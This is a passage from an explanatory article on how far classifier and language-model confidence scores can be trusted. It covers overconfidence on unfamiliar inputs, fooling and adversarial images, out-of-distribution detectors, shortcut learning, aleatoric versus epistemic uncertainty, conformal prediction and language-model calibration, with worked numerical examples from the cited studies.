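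The exclusive-or network from the second section shows both the effect and the exception. Its score should be 1 when two pixels differ and 0 when they match. If we subtract 0.5 and treat the result as a logit difference, the confidence is 0.62 for all four possible images. Along the ray of points (α, α), the difference is 1.5 − 2α once α is above 0.5. At (10, 10) it is −18.5, so the confidence in "match" is within about one hundred-millionth of 1, although the network has never received such an input. Along the opposite ray, through (−1, −1), both hidden units output 0, so the difference stays at −0.5 and the confidence at 0.62. On this ray the two classes have identical weights, a case that the theorem excludes and that Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

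Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by T only means that the input has to be about T times as far out to reach the same confidence. Setting aside low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions for these far-out inputs have high confidence.

In a radial basis function network, confidence does fall far from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms of the form e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the input and one of the training examples and γ is a positive constant. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and Hein and colleagues prove that the softmax then gives every class a probability of about 1/K. Suppose there are two classes, a single training example, γ = 1, and a logit difference of 4 at the example itself. The confidence is 0.98 at the example, 0.81 at a distance of 1,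 and 0.52 at a distance of 2. The softmax and the cross-entropy loss therefore cause the problem only when combined with logits that keep growing with distance.

Some changes to the network prevent this growth. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each input to a standard size, keeps the logits within fixed limits. Transformers normally include it. These limits stop confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be high. With two classes, a logit lead of 7 gives a confidence of 0.999.

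Rashid and colleagues add an extra class, "unfamiliar", whose logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, with positive weights. As the activations grow, their squares grow faster. If an ordinary logit is 2α and the extra one is 0.01α², the ordinary logit is larger at α = 10 (20 against 1), but the extra one is larger at α = 1,000 (10,000 against 2,000). Rashid and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network, the extra class wins far enough out along almost every ray. The proof doesn't cover closer inputs, so for those they also train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images.

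### What happens with real images

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the average confidence of four networks on several kinds of image. One network was trained on handwritten digits, one on house numbers from street photographs (the SVHN dataset), and the other two on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

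| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Images of another kind | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 (letters) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (CIFAR-10) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.57 (house numbers) | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not to 1/K, which would have been 0.01 for the last network and 0.10 for the others. For the final column, the researchers searched close to each noise image for the one that gave the network's highest confidence. The images they found still did not visibly resemble the training images.

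In another test, the researchers multiplied random noise by a growing factor, as in the theorem, until the confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for the others. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because some pixel values exceeded the maximum. But when the researchers made them valid by moving those values back into the permitted range, the confidence remained above 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the inputs in every network.

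They then added a term to the training loss that penalizes high confidence on noise, including noise images altered by a search to make the network as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.11 on altered noise, and its error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. Confidence on house numbers also fell, from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, stayed at 0.76. Training on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore gives limited protection against overconfidence on other kinds.

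### Fooling images

In the earlier paper *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would mislead a network. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps a changed version whenever it raises the network's confidence in some class. After 200 rounds, a network that classifies digits had a median confidence of 99.99 per cent in images that people could not recognize as digits.

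A version of AlexNet that sorts images into 1,000 classes was harder to fool with images that looked like static. After 20,000 rounds of the search, median confidence was about 22 per cent, but for 45 classes the search found images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. A second method, which generated regular patterns instead of separate pixels, reached a median of 88 per cent. Some of these patterns contained recognizable features of the class. The "starfish" image combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water.

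Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because training only requires a network to separate the classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" has to contain the starfish photographs but can extend far beyond them. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence whatever it shows. Hein later proved a version of this for regions that extend to infinity.

Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class helped the photograph network but not the digit network. The photograph network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and the search still found images that it classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. These networks are old, and the noise experiments show that later training methods can remove much of the confidence on meaningless patterns. Recent research has mostly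 moved to ordinary photographs of things outside the list of classes, which are harder to distinguish from familiar images.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered images.

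The direction of a change to the input matters much more than its size. In one test, random noise made digits barely readable, but a network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Far smaller changes, chosen for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this mainly to the networks' linear behavior. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, roughly the number in a standard color input, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 0.01 typically moves the logit by about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the logit rises by 15.

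Networks can be highly confident on adversarial examples. In Hein and colleagues' four ordinary networks, the average confidence on adversarial versions of the test images was at least 0.999, higher than on the original images.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images with small, deliberate changes, paired with their correct labels. Hein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was the only practical defence that later attacks had not broken, apart from methods with mathematical guarantees, which worked reasonably well only for small networks. However, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of a single design, ResNet-50, and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

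### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the confidence score can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, a separate test, called out-of-distribution detection, could identify them first. The detector computes a score for each input and rejects those that score below a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, for example so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes how several research fields have studied closely related problems separately.

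For image classifiers, an "unfamiliar" image usually shows something outside the list of classes. A foggy photograph of a cat can also differ from the training images, but the correct answer is still "cat". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark covering nearly 40 methods, therefore includes a stricter setting that tests both how well a method detects unfamiliar classes and how well it handles altered images of familiar ones.

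Two measures of a detector's performance are common. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, typically at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect separation.

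**Maximum softmax.** The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the confidence score itself. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91 per cent. Real digits tended to score even higher, so the AUROC was 90 per cent. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, it was 95 per cent. A confidence score can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still usually rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

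Confidence scores were poor at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when the two were similar. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93 per cent on blog posts, and the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of text by confidence was only 61 per cent.

**Energy.** Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, as an earlier section showed. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use that level in their energy score:

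E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Familiar inputs should have lower energy. For logits of (4, 2, 1), the exponentials add up to 64.71, so the energy is −4.17. For (0, −2, −3), they add up to 1.185, so the energy is −0.17. The confidence is 0.844 in both cases, but the energies differ by 4.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar image of a house number, but the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence lowered the average false positive rate from 51 to 33 per cent. AUROC rose by only one percentage point on average, and fell for two of the six collections.

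They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so energy should indicate how common an input is in the training data. The cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. That number could be different for every input, so training leaves the level of the logits partly undetermined. Energy also fails on very distant inputs. If the largest logit keeps growing along a ray, the energy keeps falling, and an input far from all the training data can have lower energy than any training image and so appear more familiar.

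Other detectors measure distance in the last hidden layer instead of using the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation is from the nearest class average, relative to how widely the training representations spread in each direction. A newer version first rescales all representations to the same length.

### How well detectors work now

The results depend heavily on what the unfamiliar images show. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a difficult test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation images. The researchers looked for photographs that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes and kept 655 whose subject they could identify. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

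They tried 21 detectors with each of eight classifiers. For EVA02-L, the most accurate of these, the lowest false positive rate that any of the detectors achieved was:

| Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

On the new test, the best combination of classifier and detector still accepted 64.4 per cent of the images. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, which makes the detectors look better than if they had been chosen in advance. But the new test is unusually hard, because each of its images had already led to a labelling mistake, so its results don't show what share of images a detector would accept in everyday use.

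Even with a false positive rate of 17 per cent, a detector can be wrong about most of the inputs it rejects. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs and 17 per cent of unfamiliar ones will reject 495 familiar inputs and 83 unfamiliar ones, so only about one rejection in seven is correct.

The same study tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. A detector can add the names of things outside the list and reject a photograph that matches one of those better. With names that a language model had generated as close relatives of each class, the best of these models, SigLIP2, accepted 51.3 per cent of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers supplied the correct names of everything in the test, it accepted 6.0 per cent.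 This suggests that its representations contain most of the information needed to separate the images, but in practice a detector has no list of the unfamiliar things it will meet.

How well a detector spots unfamiliar inputs also depends on how the classifier was trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found none that was best for all of them. Detection tended to improve as the networks' accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, the accuracy of the standard version, and to get very slightly worse above that. The researchers link the decline to training methods that narrow the range of the largest logits.

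They also found that the maximum-softmax detector partly confuses difficult images with unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was about 91 per cent when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but 68 per cent when it had misclassified them. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored about 90 per cent in both cases.

Detectors can perform much worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that did not use labelled examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing.

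Some good results may come from faulty tests. Researchers sometimes treat one class in a dataset as "unfamiliar", which requires removing it from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that if they don't remove it, the reported score can reflect this contamination instead of the detector's quality.

### Shortcut learning

Confidence can also mislead on familiar inputs, even when the prediction is correct and the classifier is calibrated. A network can lower its cross-entropy loss by using any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to what the labels mean.

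In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. In several comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from a hospital system that had not supplied training images. They also showed that a network could identify the hospital system from an X-ray almost perfectly. Because pneumonia rates differed greatly between the systems, such a network can predict pneumonia from signs of a scan's origin, such as the metal marker a technician places beside the patient, without using the appearance of the lungs.

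To test whether this affected the results, they varied the rates of pneumonia in the training data from two hospital systems. When the rates differed greatly, the network did better on new X-rays from those two systems than when the rates were equal, but it did not do better on X-rays from a third system. This supports the idea that the network was using the hospital as evidence, though it may also have used the lungs.

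An extreme case with invented numbers shows why calibration wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose half the X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 2 per cent of those from hospital B do. A network that recognizes only the hospital gives every patient at B a 98 per cent probability of being healthy. It is right for 98 per cent of the patients at B, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it gives them all the same answer regardless of the state of their lungs, and that answer is wrong for every sick patient. If a third hospital uses the same markers as B but 20 per cent of its X-rays show pneumonia, the network's confidence stays at 98 per cent while its accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

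Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Another of their examples is a network that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well in its training photographs. An out-of-distribution detector wouldn't flag the photographs on grass, since they are familiar. More test images from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would contain the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing networks on images that separate the shortcut from the intended evidence, such as cows on beaches.

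## What kinds of doubt does a single score leave out?

Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives two photographs the same output, 0.5 for each class. The first shows a silhouette behind a curtain that could belong to either animal. The second is a sharp picture of a hairless cat, and the training data contained no hairless cats. Training on more pictures of hairless cats would probably resolve the doubt about the second photograph, but more training wouldn't help with the first, because it doesn't show enough to identify the animal. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell these two kinds of doubt apart.

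Researchers call the doubt about the silhouette aleatoric (relating to chance) and the doubt about the hairless cat epistemic (relating to knowledge). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the usual definition in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where epistemic uncertainty is the part of the total that can be reduced and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. They quote the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at 20 per cent from so little data that the estimate is doubtful. They also note that the source of the doubt might be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once. It matters more to someone who can still collect data or take another photograph.

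### How an ensemble tries to separate them

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. On familiar inputs the networks should give similar outputs, because they were all trained to fit similar examples. On an unfamiliar input the training data constrain them less, so their outputs may differ. Developers can therefore use the disagreement between the networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

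In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed estimating uncertainty with ensembles, which developers already used to improve accuracy. Most work on the problem at the time was Bayesian, meaning it tried to keep a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set of weights. Deep ensembles were simpler, and the paper applied them to datasets as large as ImageNet.

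The standard calculation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

With two classes, entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when both have 0.5. The disagreement is

disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of the members' own entropies

The first term on the right stands for total uncertainty, the second for aleatoric uncertainty and the difference for epistemic uncertainty. Here are two ensembles with the same average output:

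| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

If everything works as intended, the silhouette produces the first row and the hairless cat the second.

The measure has some odd properties. If the members' probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total entropy would again be 0.693 and the average member entropy 0.5. The disagreement would be only 0.193, even though an even spread seems to represent complete ignorance better than members split between two confident answers. Disagreement also depends on where the members' probabilities lie. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a disagreement of 0.020, while two at 0.79 and 0.99, which are just as far apart, have a disagreement of 0.062.

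*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists both properties among the known objections and uses variance instead. If pₘ is member m's probability for a class and p̄ is the average over the members, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

Variance removes the second oddity, because it is 0.01 for both pairs of members. The paper says that variance avoids the first oddity too, but that depends on what counts as complete ignorance. The variance is still higher for the two confident camps (0.240) than for the evenly spread members (0.083).

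### Tests of the split

Researchers can test the aleatoric estimate on images that many people have labelled, because labellers should disagree about an ambiguous image. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared various methods' rankings of images by aleatoric uncertainty with a ranking by the entropy of the human labels. No method did outstandingly well, and the estimates from the entropy calculation did worse than their theoretical appeal would suggest. The Mahalanobis distance, a detector of unfamiliar inputs from the previous section, had no correlation with human disagreement. That is a strength in a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the paper suggests pairing the distance with a separate aleatoric estimate.

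In practice the two entropy-based estimates are highly correlated, and the epistemic one shrinks as models get larger. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace part of the problem to small ensembles. Suppose two members give "cat" an average probability of 0.95. They can't be further apart than 1 and 0.9, so their disagreement accounts for at most 0.036 of the total uncertainty of 0.199, and the rest counts as aleatoric whatever its real source. With 20 members and the same average, 19 could give 1 and one could give 0, and then all 0.199 would count as epistemic. Larger ensembles reduce the problem, but each extra member is another network to train and run.

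*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its models estimate epistemic uncertainty from the variance across an ensemble, and learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, separately. Only the epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors. The aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement, but only on datasets whose labels recorded that disagreement. So a model can distinguish the two kinds of doubt, at least when the data include direct evidence of one of them.

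### Is the distinction well defined?

Some researchers think the concepts are a problem as well as the estimates. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that each term has several meanings. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean how much unlimited further data would reduce the entropy of a prediction, the uncertainty about the model's weights, or the disagreement in the formula above. The disagreement is at best an estimate of the reduction from unlimited data, and it can be a poor one.

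A coin of unknown bias illustrates the difference. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the formula gives a total of 0.693, of which 0.193 is epistemic, the same as for the evenly spread ensemble. If the coin is in fact fair, unlimited tosses would leave the entropy of the next toss at 0.693, so none of it was reducible. If the coin always lands heads, unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy to 0. The figure of 0.193 is correct on average over all possible coins but can be far off for a particular coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind in simulations with similarly simple models, and the errors shrank as the models received more data.

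One proposal is to replace the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty with a calculation based on a decision. The user specifies a loss, and the uncertainty is the loss the user should expect from the best available action if the model's probabilities are right. For squared error this is the variance, and for logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is how much the user should expect this quantity to fall after collecting data according to a particular plan. The proposal still keeps the disagreement measure. In active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next, picking by disagreement worked better than picking by total entropy. This may be because disagreement is a better guide to what the next label would teach the model than to what unlimited data would.

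Whether doubt can be reduced depends on what someone is able to find out. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, say that it depends on what counts as knowledge. For example, adding training images will never identify an animal hidden behind a curtain, but a second photograph taken from the other side would.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns this into a proof that the usual definition and the usual measure contradict each other. Suppose all the training examples come from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region B every label is the same, either all 0 or all 1, and nothing in region A indicates which. Someone who knew the rule would have no doubt about the label of a new case in region B, so the measure counts the whole 0.693 as epistemic. But more data from region A would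 never reduce this doubt, so by the definition it isn't epistemic. A single label from region B would remove it. Young proposes a third category for doubt that only a different source of data can reduce. In practice, this would separate advice to collect different data from advice to collect more of the same.

Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version of the problem, in which labels in region B follow the rule 90 per cent of the time. The true epistemic term was 0.368 throughout, but the ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every member learned the same cautious answer of 0.5. These networks learned from many such problems. For the more common ensemble that learns from one dataset, Young proves for linear models that the variance between members on an unfamiliar input grows with the square of the scale of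 their random starting weights. Doubling that scale therefore quadruples the variance, even though the evidence is the same. These are toy problems in a preprint, and they don't show how large the error is in ensembles that people use in practice.

There are replies to the critics. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the competing measures are compatible, because each follows from a different choice of loss. Their starting point is the loss that the true probabilities would receive if outcomes followed the model's probabilities. For the logarithmic loss, its average over the members is

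expected loss = bias + disagreement + average member entropy

The last two terms are the usual measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the ensemble's average. Suppose every member gives the silhouette a 0.99 probability of being a cat and the true probability is 0.5. The average member entropy is 0.056, the disagreement is 0 and the bias is 0.637. The members agree perfectly but are all wrong, and nobody can calculate the bias without knowing the true probabilities. The decomposition gives the formulas a common basis but also confirms one of the critics' main points, that a model's own uncertainty can't establish whether to trust it. Alamri and colleagues also cite other defenders of the distinction, who blame its problems on the current mathematical frameworks.

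### When people disagree about the label

Most datasets give each input one label, even when people would disagree about it. CIFAR-10H instead has an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgments for each of its sentence pairs on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

A majority vote discards information about how much people disagree on a label. If 70 people out of 100 choose A for each of many similar images, the vote labels every image A. Training then pushes the network's probability for A towards 1 instead of 0.7. Temperature scaling has the same problem when developers fit it to majority-vote labels.

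*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* demonstrates this with artificial data that include a cluster of points with a 70 per cent chance of one label and 30 per cent of another. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against the voted labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised it from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent against labels drawn from the true probabilities. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, fitting to the voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and fitting to the full human distributions gave 3.18, so the voted labels left the network much too confident. Fitting to one randomly chosen person's label per image corrected this as well as using all the labels did, because over many images the random choices reproduce the 70–30 split.

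In the July preprint *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) looked for the same effect in nine settings: three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. In each setting, he fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distributions of human labels, then measured both against the human distributions on further examples. The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine settings, by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs.

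The preprint has one author and uses small models, the largest with 340 million parameters. On one part of ChaosNLI, the models chose the right answer out of three only 50 to 53 per cent of the time. The second temperature was also expected to do better, because Dogah tuned it to the same kind of target that he used for the comparison. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and suggest that single labels do little harm for images on which people mostly agree, but much more for sentences on which they don't. However, he fitted the two temperatures on different examples, which may explain part of the gaps.

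### Conformal prediction

Instead of reporting one class with a score, a classifier can report a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets from any trained classifier. In the common "split" version, developers hold back some labelled examples for calibration. With 99 of these and a target of 90 per cent, a simple form works as follows:

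1. For each calibration example, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A high score means that the network did badly on that example.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (In general, multiply the number of examples plus one by the target, here 100 × 0.9, and round up.)
3. For a new input, compute the same score for every class, and keep the classes whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

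If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for cat, dog and rabbit gets the set {cat}. One with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets all three animals. With more classes, every probability may be below 0.2, which leaves the set empty.

The method works because of how the new example's score for its correct class ranks alongside the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90 per cent probability of being among the 90 smallest, and the set contains the correct class exactly when it is. The argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible, so a bad network still reaches the target, but with larger sets.

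The guarantee holds on average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't apply to each input separately. Suppose 80 per cent of inputs are easy and their prediction sets always contain the right class, while the prediction sets for the other 20 per cent contain it half the time. The overall coverage is 80 + 10 = 90 per cent, but the coverage for hard inputs is only 50 per cent.

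If the new inputs come from a different source than the calibration data, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on the calibration labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites work on skin images in which sets calibrated on labels chosen by vote fell short of the target by up to 10 per cent when tested against the range of expert opinion.

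In this simple form, conformal prediction can't distinguish the silhouette from the hairless cat either. Both images have a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, so both get the set {cat, dog}.

### Adding the energy score

In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to make the prediction sets depend on information that the softmax discards. In their example, one network gave two CIFAR-100 images confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly but misclassified the second, ranking the true class 27th. The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, and a lower score should mean a more familiar input. It was −32.49 for the first image and −14.08 for the second.

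The method multiplies each conformal score by a factor that is close to the negative energy when the negative energy is large, which has the same effect as giving each input its own cut-off. The cut-off for the second image is about 2.3 times as high as for the first (32.49 divided by 14.08), so more classes can enter its set. The guarantee of average coverage still holds because the method multiplies the calibration scores in the same way.

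They tested this with several scoring rules. One of them, APS, scores a class by adding up the probabilities from the most probable class down to that one. It gave these average set sizes:

| Images | Target coverage | Without energy | With energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 |

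Energy made almost no difference at the 90 per cent target. At 99 per cent, it made the sets noticeably smaller for the same coverage, but they still averaged 33 classes, which is a lot for a person to consider.

The effect on unfamiliar images depended heavily on the scoring rule. When the researchers gave the CIFAR-100 network photographs of scenes, with a 90 per cent target, the average APS set grew from 6.18 of the 100 classes without energy to 86.76 with it. Coverage has no meaning here, since none of the network's classes is correct, but a set that large is a clear warning. With two other rules, RAPS and SAPS, the sets grew only from about 3.7 to 5.5 classes. Familiar images got about three classes under those rules, so a user could easily mistake an unfamiliar scene for a slightly difficult familiar image.

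## Do a language model's probabilities mean the same thing?

An image classifier outputs one list of probabilities per image. A language model outputs one list per token, and an answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Both use a softmax to compute the probabilities and are trained with cross-entropy loss, but a language model's probabilities are about which token comes next, not whether a statement is true.

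### One classification per token

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it is a classifier with 50,257 classes. Producing text with it is a loop:

1. The network takes in the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability.
2. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is known as sampling.
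3. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end.

A language model's training labels are the tokens that came next in its training texts, so the loss is lowest when each token's probability matches how often it follows in similar text. If 30 per cent of the texts on some subject repeat a popular misconception, the probability that minimises the loss for the misconception is 0.3, even though it is false.

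The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model gives these probabilities (invented, and leaving out the token that ends each answer):

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.29 |
| It's Paris | 0.08 × 0.97 | 0.08 |

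The most probable string has a probability of only 0.55, but all three strings give the same answer, and their combined probability is 0.92. Longer strings also tend to have lower probabilities. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole string has a probability of about 0.37, even if every word is true.

A common way to correct for length is to use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. It gives 0.99 for the 100-token answer but only 0.74 for "The capital is Paris", where most of the doubt was about how to begin the sentence. The geometric mean can also hide a doubtful fact. If a 20-token sentence contains a name with a probability of 0.10 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is 0.88.

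### Three measures of confidence

Researchers get around these problems in different ways, and the resulting numbers all go by the name of "confidence".

**Token probability** works best as a measure of confidence when each possible answer is a single token. For example, the prompt can list the options as A, B, C and D, and the confidence is the probability of the letter the model picks.

**Agreement among samples** suits open-ended questions. The experimenter samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Grouping by meaning solves the problem of paraphrases, but the model must run 50 times, and another language model usually has to judge which answers mean the same thing.

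**Stated confidence** is a number, such as "90 per cent" or "8 out of 10", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. The number is a string of tokens. No formula ties it to the probabilities inside the network, so any connection with accuracy must come from training.

The three can give different confidences for the same answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to answer A half the time and to B the other half, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it has reached. Token probability gives a confidence of 0.99, while agreement gives 0.5. In such a model, the probability of the final token mostly measures whether the conclusion follows from the preceding text, which may contain a mistake. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that repeats the same misconception in all 50 samples gets a confidence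 of 1.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a large body of text with the cross-entropy loss, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of responses that people rate highly.

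Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the options were lettered, and calibration improved with size. But this result depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

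They also turned open questions into true-or-false questions. The model first proposed an answer, then a second prompt asked whether that answer was true or false, and the probability the model gave to "true" was taken as its confidence. This probability was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it became reasonably reliable with 20 examples.

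In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its sampled answers would be right. After training on trivia, the model distinguished new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. The ability carried over only weakly to school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.624.

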